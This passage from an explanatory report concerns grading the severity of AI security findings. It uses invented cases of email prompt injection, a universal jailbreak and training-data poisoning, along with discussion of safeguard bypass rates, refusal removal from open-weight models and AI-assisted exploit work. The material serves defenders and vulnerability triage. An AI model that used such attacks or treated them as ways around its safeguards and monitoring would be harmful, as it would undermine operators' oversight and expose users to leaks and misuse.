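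The problem appears in real scores. Moia and colleagues multiplied OWASP's average likelihood by its average impact for each threat. A threat that scored 33.06 is "medium" in OWASP's own matrix, while one that scored 24.37 is "high". The problem also affects studies of agreement. Wunder and colleagues' measure of agreement was 0.75 when scorers split mainly between "network" and "adjacent", but 0.33 when they split between "network" and "local", though the splits were about equally lopsided. The measure treats "adjacent" as one step from "network" and "local" as two, although nobody has established that the steps are equal.

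Defenders of scoring can reply that a score needs no exact meaning if its purpose is to put findings in a useful order, and that researchers can test whether it does. EPSS supports this reply. Its inputs include the same CVSS metrics, but their weights come from observed attacks, and anyone can compare its predictions with later attacks. Even the plain CVSS score predicts attacks somewhat better than chance. Most participants in Wunder and colleagues' study called CVSS inconsistent but still found it useful.

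The reply works only for scores that someone has tested. Nobody has compared the points on Anthropic's scale, or the ten equally weighted factors in OWASP's AIVSS, with a record of real attacks, because no adequate record exists. Such a record could eventually justify the weights for effort, but not how heavily to weigh impact relative to effort, because how often attackers use a technique doesn't show how much harm each use does.

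## Choosing a rule for adjusting severity

No record of real attacks on AI systems is good enough to set the weights in a severity score, so an operator has to choose a rule by deciding what the score should measure. Expected loss is the natural candidate because it roughly equals the harm a repair would prevent.

### Expected loss

Timely detection adds one more term to the earlier formula for risk:

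expected loss = N × p × H × (1 − d)

N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the share that succeed, H is the harm from a successful attack that nobody interrupts, and d is the share of that harm the operator prevents by catching attacks in time.

Attacker cost mainly affects N. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. A high discovery cost reduces the number of attackers, and a high per-use cost reduces how often each one tries. An attack that is hard to detect has a low d, so more of the harm gets through. It also has a higher N, because attackers who go unnoticed keep their accounts and their technique. If two attacks do the same damage, the one that has a lower attacker cost and is harder to detect therefore has the higher expected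 loss, which is the case for letting both factors raise severity.

The table applies the formula to the three invented findings, with invented annual figures.

| Finding | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm prevented by detection | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: email injection | 400 | 25% | $5,000 | None | $500,000 |
| B: universal jailbreak | 10 | 80% | $2 million | 25% | $12 million |
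| C: poisoned training data | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | 50% | $40 million | None | $1 million |

Attacker cost can change the result far more than detection can. The number of attempts varies 8,000-fold between A and C, and detection would have to prevent 90% of the harm to have as large an effect as a tenfold fall in attempts.

The terms with the widest range are also the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

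In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of expected-loss calculation to work out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. They could produce illustrative figures for cyber attacks, but found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. Expected loss is therefore a good guide to whether a factor should raise or lower a grade, but operators can rarely calculate it for the findings that worry them most.

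### Four rules, three findings

Most operators use ratings instead of estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that a grader rates each finding from 1 to 5 for impact, ease (5 is easiest for the attacker) and detection difficulty (5 is hardest to notice).

| Finding | Impact | Ease | Detection difficulty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | Leaks one person's mail; takes one email; leaves an ordinary log line |
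| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | Enables expert-level cyber attacks; takes 40 expert hours and $2,000; sets off flags that somebody reads promptly |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | Leaks secrets across a company; needs write access to training data; leaves no trace after training |

Four simple rules can turn these ratings into an order:

- **Sum.** The grader adds the three ratings.
- **Product.** The grader multiplies them, as engineers traditionally do in failure mode and effects analysis.
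- **Lookup table.** The grader asks whether the attack is cheap (ease of 4 or 5) and whether it is hard to detect (4 or 5). An impact of 4 or 5 is high if neither is true and critical otherwise. An impact of 3 is low, medium or high, depending on whether neither, one or both are true.
- **Gate with a floor.** If the attack gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, the finding is informational and scoring ends. Otherwise the grader takes the product and calls it low below 10, medium from 10, high from 30 and critical from 60. A finding with an impact of 5 can't fall below high.

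| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 | A, C, B |
| Product | 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 | 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 | A, B, C |
| Lookup table | Both true: high | Neither true: high | One true: critical | C, then A and B |
| Gate with a floor | 60: critical | 30: high | 25: medium, raised to high | A, then B and C |

All four orders are different. B and C have the same impact, so their order depends on whether their other two ratings are added or multiplied. B's are 3 and 2, and C's are more uneven, at 1 and 5. Adding puts C first, by 6 to 5, and multiplying puts B first, also by 6 to 5.

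The lookup table ranks C highest because it starts from impact and requires only one aggravating factor to raise the severity. The floor keeps C from being graded medium but doesn't limit A's grade, so A, a leak of individual mailboxes, still ranks above two attacks with the highest possible impact. An operator who wants to prevent that also needs a ceiling.

The gate doesn't change any severity ratings here, because all three attacks give attackers something new. If other available models could do everything B unlocks, the gate would lower B from high to informational. The other three rules would not change B's severity unless the grader also lowered its impact rating.

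B has by far the highest expected loss in the invented figures, but none of the rules ranks it first because of the size of the rating steps. C does 8,000 times as much harm per success as A, and A has 8,000 times as many attempts as C, so these differences cancel in expected loss. In the ratings, the difference in harm counts for two points and the difference in attempts counts for four.

Adding the ratings would work if every step, on every factor, stood for the same multiple, such as ten times more. Adding would then amount to multiplying the underlying quantities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But to define the steps that way, graders would need at least rough estimates of N and H, and they use ratings to avoid making those estimates.

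In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) defend a sum on different grounds. They scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, giving up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for impact. They rejected a product because a single zero would make the whole score zero. For example, an inexperienced user might accidentally produce a working, self-spreading attack without any clear intention of using it. A product would score that case at zero, but Anthropic would want to know about it.

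This is a good argument for deciding which accounts to investigate, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A finding is different because the attack is impossible if the attacker can't get one essential ingredient. Their score also rises with the attacker's skill, whereas a finding that requires skill should usually get a lower grade.

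In their analysis, removing technical skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely moved the rest. A team that uses a sum can run the same check, dropping each factor in turn to learn which ones affect its decisions.

### Grading impact alone

One way to avoid these problems is to base severity on impact alone and leave attacker cost and detection difficulty to whoever sets priorities. Barlow comes close to this view when she argues for grading harmful outcomes instead of clever bypasses. The position depends on impact being steadier than the other factors, a company having less room to argue down a grade based on impact alone, and somebody taking cost and detection into account later.

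The first premise is largely right, because the cost of using a jailbreak can drop sharply overnight if somebody publishes it, while the harm from one use stays the same. Finding C is the best argument for grading impact alone. Its Common Criteria rating ranged from Basic to High depending on which attacker the grader assumed, so impact may be the only thing graders can agree on.

The premise about arguing down grades is only partly true. AI Frontiers criticizes developers for contesting the severity of reported jailbreaks, and an effort score gives them something else to dispute. But the dispute over Claude Fable 5 was mainly about impact, meaning what the jailbreak let attackers do.

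The third premise is the weakest. Resilient Cyber pointed out that most organisations never adjusted published CVSS scores for their own systems, so an operator can't count on anyone to take the later step. In Finding B, if somebody posts the jailbreak online, attackers no longer need 40 hours or any skill with models, and their number might grow a thousandfold. The impact grade would stay the same, so if the operator's deadlines depend on it, its engineers would have no new reason to hurry when speed matters most.

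### Letting cost and detection move the grade

The opposite position is that the grade should always follow expected loss. It assumes that people use grades to allocate work, that attacker cost and detection difficulty affect how much harm occurs, and that graders can estimate both well enough.

Finding A is the strongest case for this. Each success exposes one mailbox, which would rate as medium impact. But at 400 emails a year, the attack opens about 100 mailboxes, and nobody notices. An operator that left A in a queue of medium findings would be ignoring a steady loss it could probably reduce cheaply.

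The first two premises hold, at least for an organisation that works from a single grade. The third often fails because expert estimates of N are unreliable. If a grader's estimate of N is wrong by a factor of 100, the expected loss is wrong by the same factor.

The product rule grades finding C medium because so few people can write to the training data, but one contributor with a grudge would be enough to carry out the attack. Its expected loss of $1 million a year is also misleading, because the operator would lose nothing in most years and then $40 million at once, which might put it out of business. If the attack killed people instead, the years without an attack would not make up for the deaths.

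### Limits on how far the grade moves

A third position lets attacker cost and detection difficulty adjust the grade but sets a minimum grade for findings with catastrophic impact. Its main premise is that underrating such a finding can do far more harm than overrating it. Suppose treating C as high instead of medium costs the operator $200,000 in extra engineering and prevents the attack. The extra work pays for itself if the chance of a $40 million loss is above 0.5%, since $200,000 is 0.5% of $40 million. A grader who knows little about N can rarely rule out a chance that small.

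The position also assumes that graders can recognise catastrophic impact and that few findings qualify, and these assumptions are weaker. Reporters already have an incentive to overstate severity, and a floor gives them another reason to describe the worst imaginable outcome. If a third of an operator's findings end up at the floor, the floor no longer helps anyone choose between them. Graders can limit this by applying the floor only when the reporter has demonstrated the dangerous capability or an expert has confirmed that the harm would follow.

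The hardest case for this position is a version of C that only a senior engineer with access to everything could carry out. That engineer could copy the secrets directly, so poisoning the training data adds almost nothing, yet a floor would keep the finding at high permanently. Applying the gate first, by comparing the attack with what the same attacker could already do, avoids this problem.

With those two conditions, this is the most defensible of the three positions for AI findings. A workable rule starts from the impact band and lets attacker cost and detection difficulty together move it by at most one band. If an impact of 3 starts at medium and 5 starts at critical, A can rise to high and B and C can fall only to high, so A can tie with them but never outrank them.

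The two industry scales for jailbreaks each contain part of this rule. Anthropic doesn't let graders go below the calculated score, but that score already includes deductions for attacker effort, so impact alone doesn't set a minimum severity. The Frontier Model Forum's scale is closer to the rule because, as Tom's Hardware describes it, capability gain sets both the minimum and maximum severity.

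### Turning testers' hours into deterred attackers

Before lowering a grade because an attack takes effort, a grader needs to know how many attackers that effort would stop. Clymer and colleagues developed a method for estimating this as part of an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who seek an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm. Only attempts lasting more than two weeks count.

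The method has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long they spend evading safeguards as the number of answers grows.
3. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year, how much time attackers are willing to spend, and how the chance of success rises with time.
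4. The developer adds the testers' evasion time to the time an attacker would need anyway, and recalculates the risk.

In symbols, with a attempts a year and damage D for each success,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how attackers' available time is distributed and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards change p(t). If a piece of work takes w weeks and evading the safeguards takes another E weeks, an attacker needs w + E weeks to reach the chance of success that w weeks would otherwise have given.

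The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 60% | 0.1% | About 0 |
| 10 weeks | 30% | 2% | 0.1% (3 weeks of work, 7 of evasion) |
| 30 weeks | 10% | 10% | 2% (10 weeks of work, 20 of evasion) |

With 100 attempts a year, the expected number of successes without safeguards is

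100 × (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 1.66

and with them it is

100 × (0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.23

The safeguards prevent 86% of the successes. If attackers would have managed 0.06 successes a year without an AI assistant, the assistant with its safeguards adds 0.17 a year. In this model, the same number of people start with or without safeguards. Safeguards deter them by using up the time they are willing to spend.

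By the same calculation, a one-time delay may barely reduce the expected number of successes. Suppose an attacker who is prepared to spend ten 40-hour weeks finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, as AISI's expert did, and it then works on every later request. The attacker loses 7 hours out of 400, or less than 2%, and the expected number of successes returns to nearly 1.66. Even a novice who took ten times as long would lose less than a fifth of their time. Seven hours is therefore a weak reason to lower a grade when the people who could cause the harm have to spend months on it anyway.

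Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. That margin exists because the simulated attackers need weeks or months to finish. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle faster harms, and they describe their work as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is mainly useful to a grader for showing that the hours that count are the ones an attacker has to spend repeatedly.

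### When a high cost should not lower the grade

Unless there is good reason to think that a technique will stay with one person, the grade should reflect the cost of using it rather than the cost of discovering it. Once a technique is shared or sold, its development cost deters few attackers. Finding B cost about $6,000 to develop, but someone selling it to 100 buyers could recover that by charging each of them $60. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. That market price is a better measure of attacker cost than the hours the discoverer spent. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) similarly defines exploitability as the difficulty of an attack for someone who already knows that the flaw exists.

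Cost also makes little difference when the likely attacker can easily pay. FAR.AI's testing limit of $14,200 is about 0.14% of the $10 million that RAND assigns to leading state-sponsored groups. If those groups are the ones who would want to sabotage a power grid, a cost that stops hobbyists hardly changes the expected loss from sabotage. A grader should compare the cost with the budgets of people who want that harm, and should not use the novices in Clymer and colleagues' model to represent a state.

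A third exception applies when one success does all the damage. Suppose 1,000 people try an attack and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 5, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995^1000 = 99%

If a higher cost cuts the number of people who try from 1,000 to 100, the expected number of successes falls tenfold, from 5 to 0.5, but the chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 39%. For leaked mailboxes, the tenfold fall is the right measure, because each success adds to the harm. If the first thief of a model's weights posts them online, later thefts add little harm, so the grader should use the smaller fall.

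Finally, a high cost may only move attackers to other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the leaderboard's press release, notes that someone refused by one model can take the same request to another. The operator of the stronger model can fairly count this as fewer attacks on its own service, but shouldn't claim that total harm has fallen by the same amount.

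### When visibility should not lower the grade

If nobody reads the clear records an attack leaves, d stays at zero and the attack is no less harmful. The grader therefore needs evidence that the monitoring works in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters for contractors' chats, though it still rated the risk no higher than "low". A severity grade that relied on those filters would have needed the same correction.

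Visibility also can't reduce harm that is immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" among its criteria for the dangers the company prepares for in advance. The same criterion suits individual findings. If an agent sends a password to an attacker, an alarm a minute later is useful only if the operator can change the password before the attacker uses it. If the agent sends a private email instead, an alarm can't undo the disclosure.

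But an alarm that comes too late for the first victim may still protect others. Suppose an attacker sends Finding A's email to 100 employees, one at a time, and the tenth recipient reports it. If the employer immediately removes the message and blocks further copies, the attacker opens about 2.5 mailboxes instead of 25. Visibility would justify a lower grade for the campaign as a whole, though not for the harm to the people already affected. If a single success were catastrophic, visibility would not justify any reduction.

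The last exception applies when the attacker's cost already includes detection, either because the grader has counted the price of flagged attempts or because testers have added time for each ban, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Suppose that bans discourage 60% of attempts, leaving 40% of the original expected loss. A grader who then takes off another 60% because "most attackers get caught" would count the same bans twice and get 16%. A second reduction is legitimate only for a separate effect. If the operator also prevents a quarter of the harm from the remaining attacks by interrupting some of them, the correct figure is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%.

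## Recording a grade and revising it

If a grader records only "high", other people can't check the grade. They need to know the figures behind it, which attacker the grader had in mind, and whether the cost already includes bans. The figures also need dates, because an attack can become cheaper or harder to notice after it is graded.

### A record for Finding B

The table is a full record for Finding B, the universal jailbreak that gets a model to carry out expert-level cyber attacks. All the details are invented.

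| Field | Entry | Evidence kept with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact | Critical: the model carries out attacks that no other available tool can | Sealed outputs; names and versions of the tools in the comparison |
| Discovery cost | 40 expert hours and $2,000 in model charges, or $6,000 at $100 an hour | Work log and invoices |
| Per-use cost | One minute and $1 per attempt, or $1.25 in charges per success | Invoices from repeat tests |
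| Access | An ordinary public account | Account type |
| Knowledge and skill | To find it, expertise in manipulating models but no inside knowledge; to use it, none | Reporter's account; a trial by a novice |
| Attempts and success rate | 40 successes in 50 attempts (10 requests, five tries each) | Results for each request |
| Target | Model version, app or API, filters, settings, time of each test | Session identifiers |
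| Traces | Search: 300 flagged queries, read the same day. Use: a stored conversation with no flag | Alert times from the operator's security team, all earlier than the report |
| Adjustment | Lowered one band to high, because discovery takes 40 expert hours and only the reporter appears to have the technique | A search of stored conversations for the same approach |
| Confidence | High for the success rate, low for how many others could find the technique | Reasons for each |
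| Date | 1 December 2026; review by 1 March 2027 or after any trigger | Earlier versions of the record |

Keeping hours and dollars separate lets a reader change the assumptions. At $250 an hour, for example, the discovery cost would be $12,000. Raw impact has its own row because some operators think effort should never lower a grade. Those operators can use "critical" without adjustment.

A stricter grader might refuse to lower the grade, because RAND assumes a budget of $10,000 for a single capable professional, which would cover the $6,000 search. That grader can reject one line of this record without repeating the tests.

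The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. An observed success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% if it comes from 50 attempts, but about 38% to 96% if it comes from five. Both intervals assume that attempts are independent, so the record also includes the results for each request.

### What existing forms leave out

A CVSS score comes with a vector string that lists the scorer's answers. For Finding A, the email injection, the string would contain eleven short codes, one for each answer. One of them, AV:N, means the attacker works over a network, and another, VC:H, means a high loss of confidentiality. Anyone can recalculate the score of 8.7 from the string and dispute a particular answer. For Finding B, all six impact values could be "none", which would give a score of 0.

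CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has more detail on effort and detection. An entry can include a grade of low, medium or high for the skill an attack requires, a description of the resources it takes, and a list of indicators that it may be under way. But each entry covers a type of attack, so AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks could share one. Listing an indicator that defenders might see also doesn't show that a particular operator saw it.

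Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form, which builds on their 2025 work on flaw reporting, to record individual findings. It requires only six fields but offers up to 30, because reporters wanted a short form and the companies receiving reports wanted detail. Optional fields include reproduction steps, statistics on how reliably the flaw appears, and session identifiers that let a developer find the matching logs. In the published sample report, the field for attacker resources lists a level of access ("direct query access") but no number of queries, hours or dollars. The "detection method" field records how the reporter found the flaw, not whether the operator noticed the attack.

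Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model version and how the reporter accessed the model. Most of the 12 existing systems in the survey collected only the model's name or left the other details to free text. Reporters often can't give the version of a hosted model because the provider doesn't show it. The exact time of each test is a useful substitute because the provider can look up which version was running then.

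### What bug bounties accept as proof

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts biological weapons information. It gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with its current filters, then pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. In its published rules, Anthropic sets no minimum reproduction rate and doesn't ask how long the jailbreak took to find.

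Other programmes ask for different proof. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept for ordinary security flaws, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who report jailbreaks by email for enough detail to replicate them. 0DIN's 70% threshold applies to the quality of an answer, so it isn't a reproduction rate either.

A minimum success rate would keep reviewers from investigating flukes, but it could exclude serious attacks. If a programme required success in half of all attempts, it would reject Finding A, which succeeds 25% of the time, even though an attacker who sends four independent emails has a 68% chance of at least one success. A better rule would require reporters to give both successes and attempts, and let the grader interpret the rate for that kind of attack.

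The table shows which parts of Finding B's record each form would lack.

| Field | CVSS 4.0 string | CAPEC entry | FLARE-AI form | Anthropic's biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw impact | Yes, for data and systems | Typical impact only | Yes | Yes, from the answers |
| Discovery and per-use cost | No | Resources, in words | No | No |
| Access | Yes | In words | Yes | Set by the programme |
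| Knowledge and skill | No | Skill only | No separate field | No |
| Attempts and success rate | No | No | Optional | Results on set questions |
| Version and safeguards | No | No | Version; no separate field for safeguards | Set by the programme |
| Traces and who confirmed them | No | Possible signs only | Session identifiers only | No |
| Adjustment and reason | Changed values, no reasons | No | No | No |
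| Confidence | No | No | No | No |
| Date | No | Date of the entry | Yes | Not in the published rules |

### How laboratories receive jailbreak reports

Even a complete record is of little use if the developer has no way to receive it. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI criticised the current reporting arrangements. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

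Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let researchers describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The secrecy terms also affect grading. Anthropic's biology bounty forbids researchers to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If the researcher stays silent, the second company can't grade the weakness, and outsiders can't check the first company's grade.

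Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had their own disputes with developers, and one unanswered email is weak evidence of how a company treats reports in general. But the secrecy terms are public and as restrictive as the article describes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may justify a slow repair, but a company can acknowledge and record a report on the day it arrives.

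The article accepts that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret, but recommends that developers publish grading criteria an outside expert could apply and allow appeals to an independent assessor. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports and pass them to every affected company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already lets anyone report without a non-disclosure agreement and tell other affected developers. FLARE-AI could eventually do some of a clearinghouse's routing, but at its July launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

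An operator can keep a record secret and later prove that it didn't change the grade. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a way to do this for software flaws that Claude has found. Anthropic computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The record includes the reproduction steps and separate severity grades from Claude and an outside security firm. Once Anthropic releases the record, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the earlier one. An operator could publish a hash for Finding B on the day of grading and release the record after the repair. A matching hash would prove that the grade is the original, though not that it was right.

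### What should trigger a new grade

Some events should make a grader reopen a record immediately. The table applies them to Finding B.

| Event | What changes | Effect on Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes or sells the technique | Discovery cost falls to almost nothing for other attackers | Back to critical |
| Somebody builds a tool that runs it against many targets | Each further target takes almost no work | Back to critical |
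| The developer releases a new model | Success rate and impact may both change | Repeat the 50 attempts and the comparison with other tools |
| The developer adds a filter | Success rate may fall | Repeat the attempts with reworded versions |
| The operator stops storing conversations | Nobody can check whether others are using the technique | Back to critical, because the reduction relied on that check |
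| A public tool matches everything the jailbreak unlocks | The jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything new | Informational |

Publication is the easiest of these to miss. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgent it is. Of the existing forms in the survey, only those from CERT/CC and Google's vulnerability programme included this question.

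One repeat test of a new filter is not enough to justify lowering a grade. If all 50 attempts now fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, and that result covers only the wording tested. If an attacker can get past the filter by rephrasing the prompt, the attack takes very little extra effort.

When a public tool becomes able to do what a jailbreak allows, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the grader should record which tool matches the jailbreak and on what tasks, because a tool that does only half of what Finding B allows isn't a match.

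Since Anthropic's scale allows for findings that are worse in combination, a grader has to compare each new report with the unresolved ones. The record also needs a fixed review date, in case everyone misses an event that should prompt a review.

### What skilled attack work cost in 2026

A new AI model can make an attack cheaper even if the system under attack hasn't changed. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash. Researchers gave the smaller model public information about two known flaws, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40 at the developer's prices (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Assuming the person's time costs $100 an hour, the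 20 minutes cost about $33, more than the model's eight hours, and the total was about $54.

That is the cost of a single success, not an average. On a separate test of browser exploits, the larger GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. If each attempt cost $20.40 and succeeded at that rate, the average success would cost about $167 in model charges, which is still less than two hours of expert time at the same assumed wage.

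Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* argues that the danger is less accessible than Anthropic suggests. It estimates that renting hardware to run the larger model privately would cost $8,422 for 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, generated over eleven and a half days. But the estimate assumes that eight expensive chips produce only 100 tokens a second in total, whereas a shared service can use the same hardware to handle many requests. Even $8,422 would fit within RAND's budget for a single professional.

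An attacker who pays $20 to use the developer's service leaves records there, and the developer can close the account. Running a private copy costs more, but no outside operator can see what the attacker does with it. Anthropic estimated that removing most of the smaller model's refusals cost $4,400 in computing. This is in effect a discovery cost, because one person can pay it and share the modified copy with everyone else.

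The safeguards on the original GLM-5.3 added little to an attacker's cost. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's Chinese developer, so it has an interest in this contrast. The US government's CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

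In the attack on HAWK, AI did much harder work at a higher cost. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model charges. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no deployed system used HAWK.

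A cost of $100,000 would still stop most individuals. The same money would pay for 1,000 hours of expert time at $100 an hour, so the model wasn't obviously cheaper than people. The model did change who could do the work, because the researcher guiding it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes the related point that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools that specialists already knew.

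### Why grades that depend on expertise age fastest

An expert takes years to train, but a developer can give thousands of customers much of the same ability on the day it releases a model. Access usually spreads more slowly. For example, an attacker who needs write access to one company's training data still has to get it from that company, even after a new model is released.

Under the Common Criteria, an attack that takes an expert six months, using public information and ordinary equipment, scores 17 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 23 is rated High. If a proficient person with an AI model can do the same work in a week, the total is 4, which is Basic. Counting a restricted model as specialised equipment raises the total to 8, which is still Basic.

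For Finding C, the attack in which an outsider gets hired to poison training data scored 22, including 15 for the five months it takes to get the job. If a model supplied all the necessary skill, the score would fall by only 3, to 19, which is one band lower. The model could write the 250 documents, but getting hired would still take five months.

Checking the result can still require experts. In the same project, Anthropic had Claude improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model took about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The need for expert checking gives a system limited protection, because an attacker can often test an attack by running it. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it could be tested this way.

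A grader can use an assumed rate of decline to set a review date. If the cost of an attack halves every h months, a cost C falls to an attacker's budget B after

h × log₂(C/B) months

If h is six months, a $100,000 attack would come within a $10,000 budget after about 20 months. Real costs can fall much more suddenly. On one of Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of tasks, while its predecessor and two other popular open-weight models succeeded on none. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the developer held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. If a grade is lower because few people have the necessary skill, a release like that should prompt a new test even if the review date is a year away.
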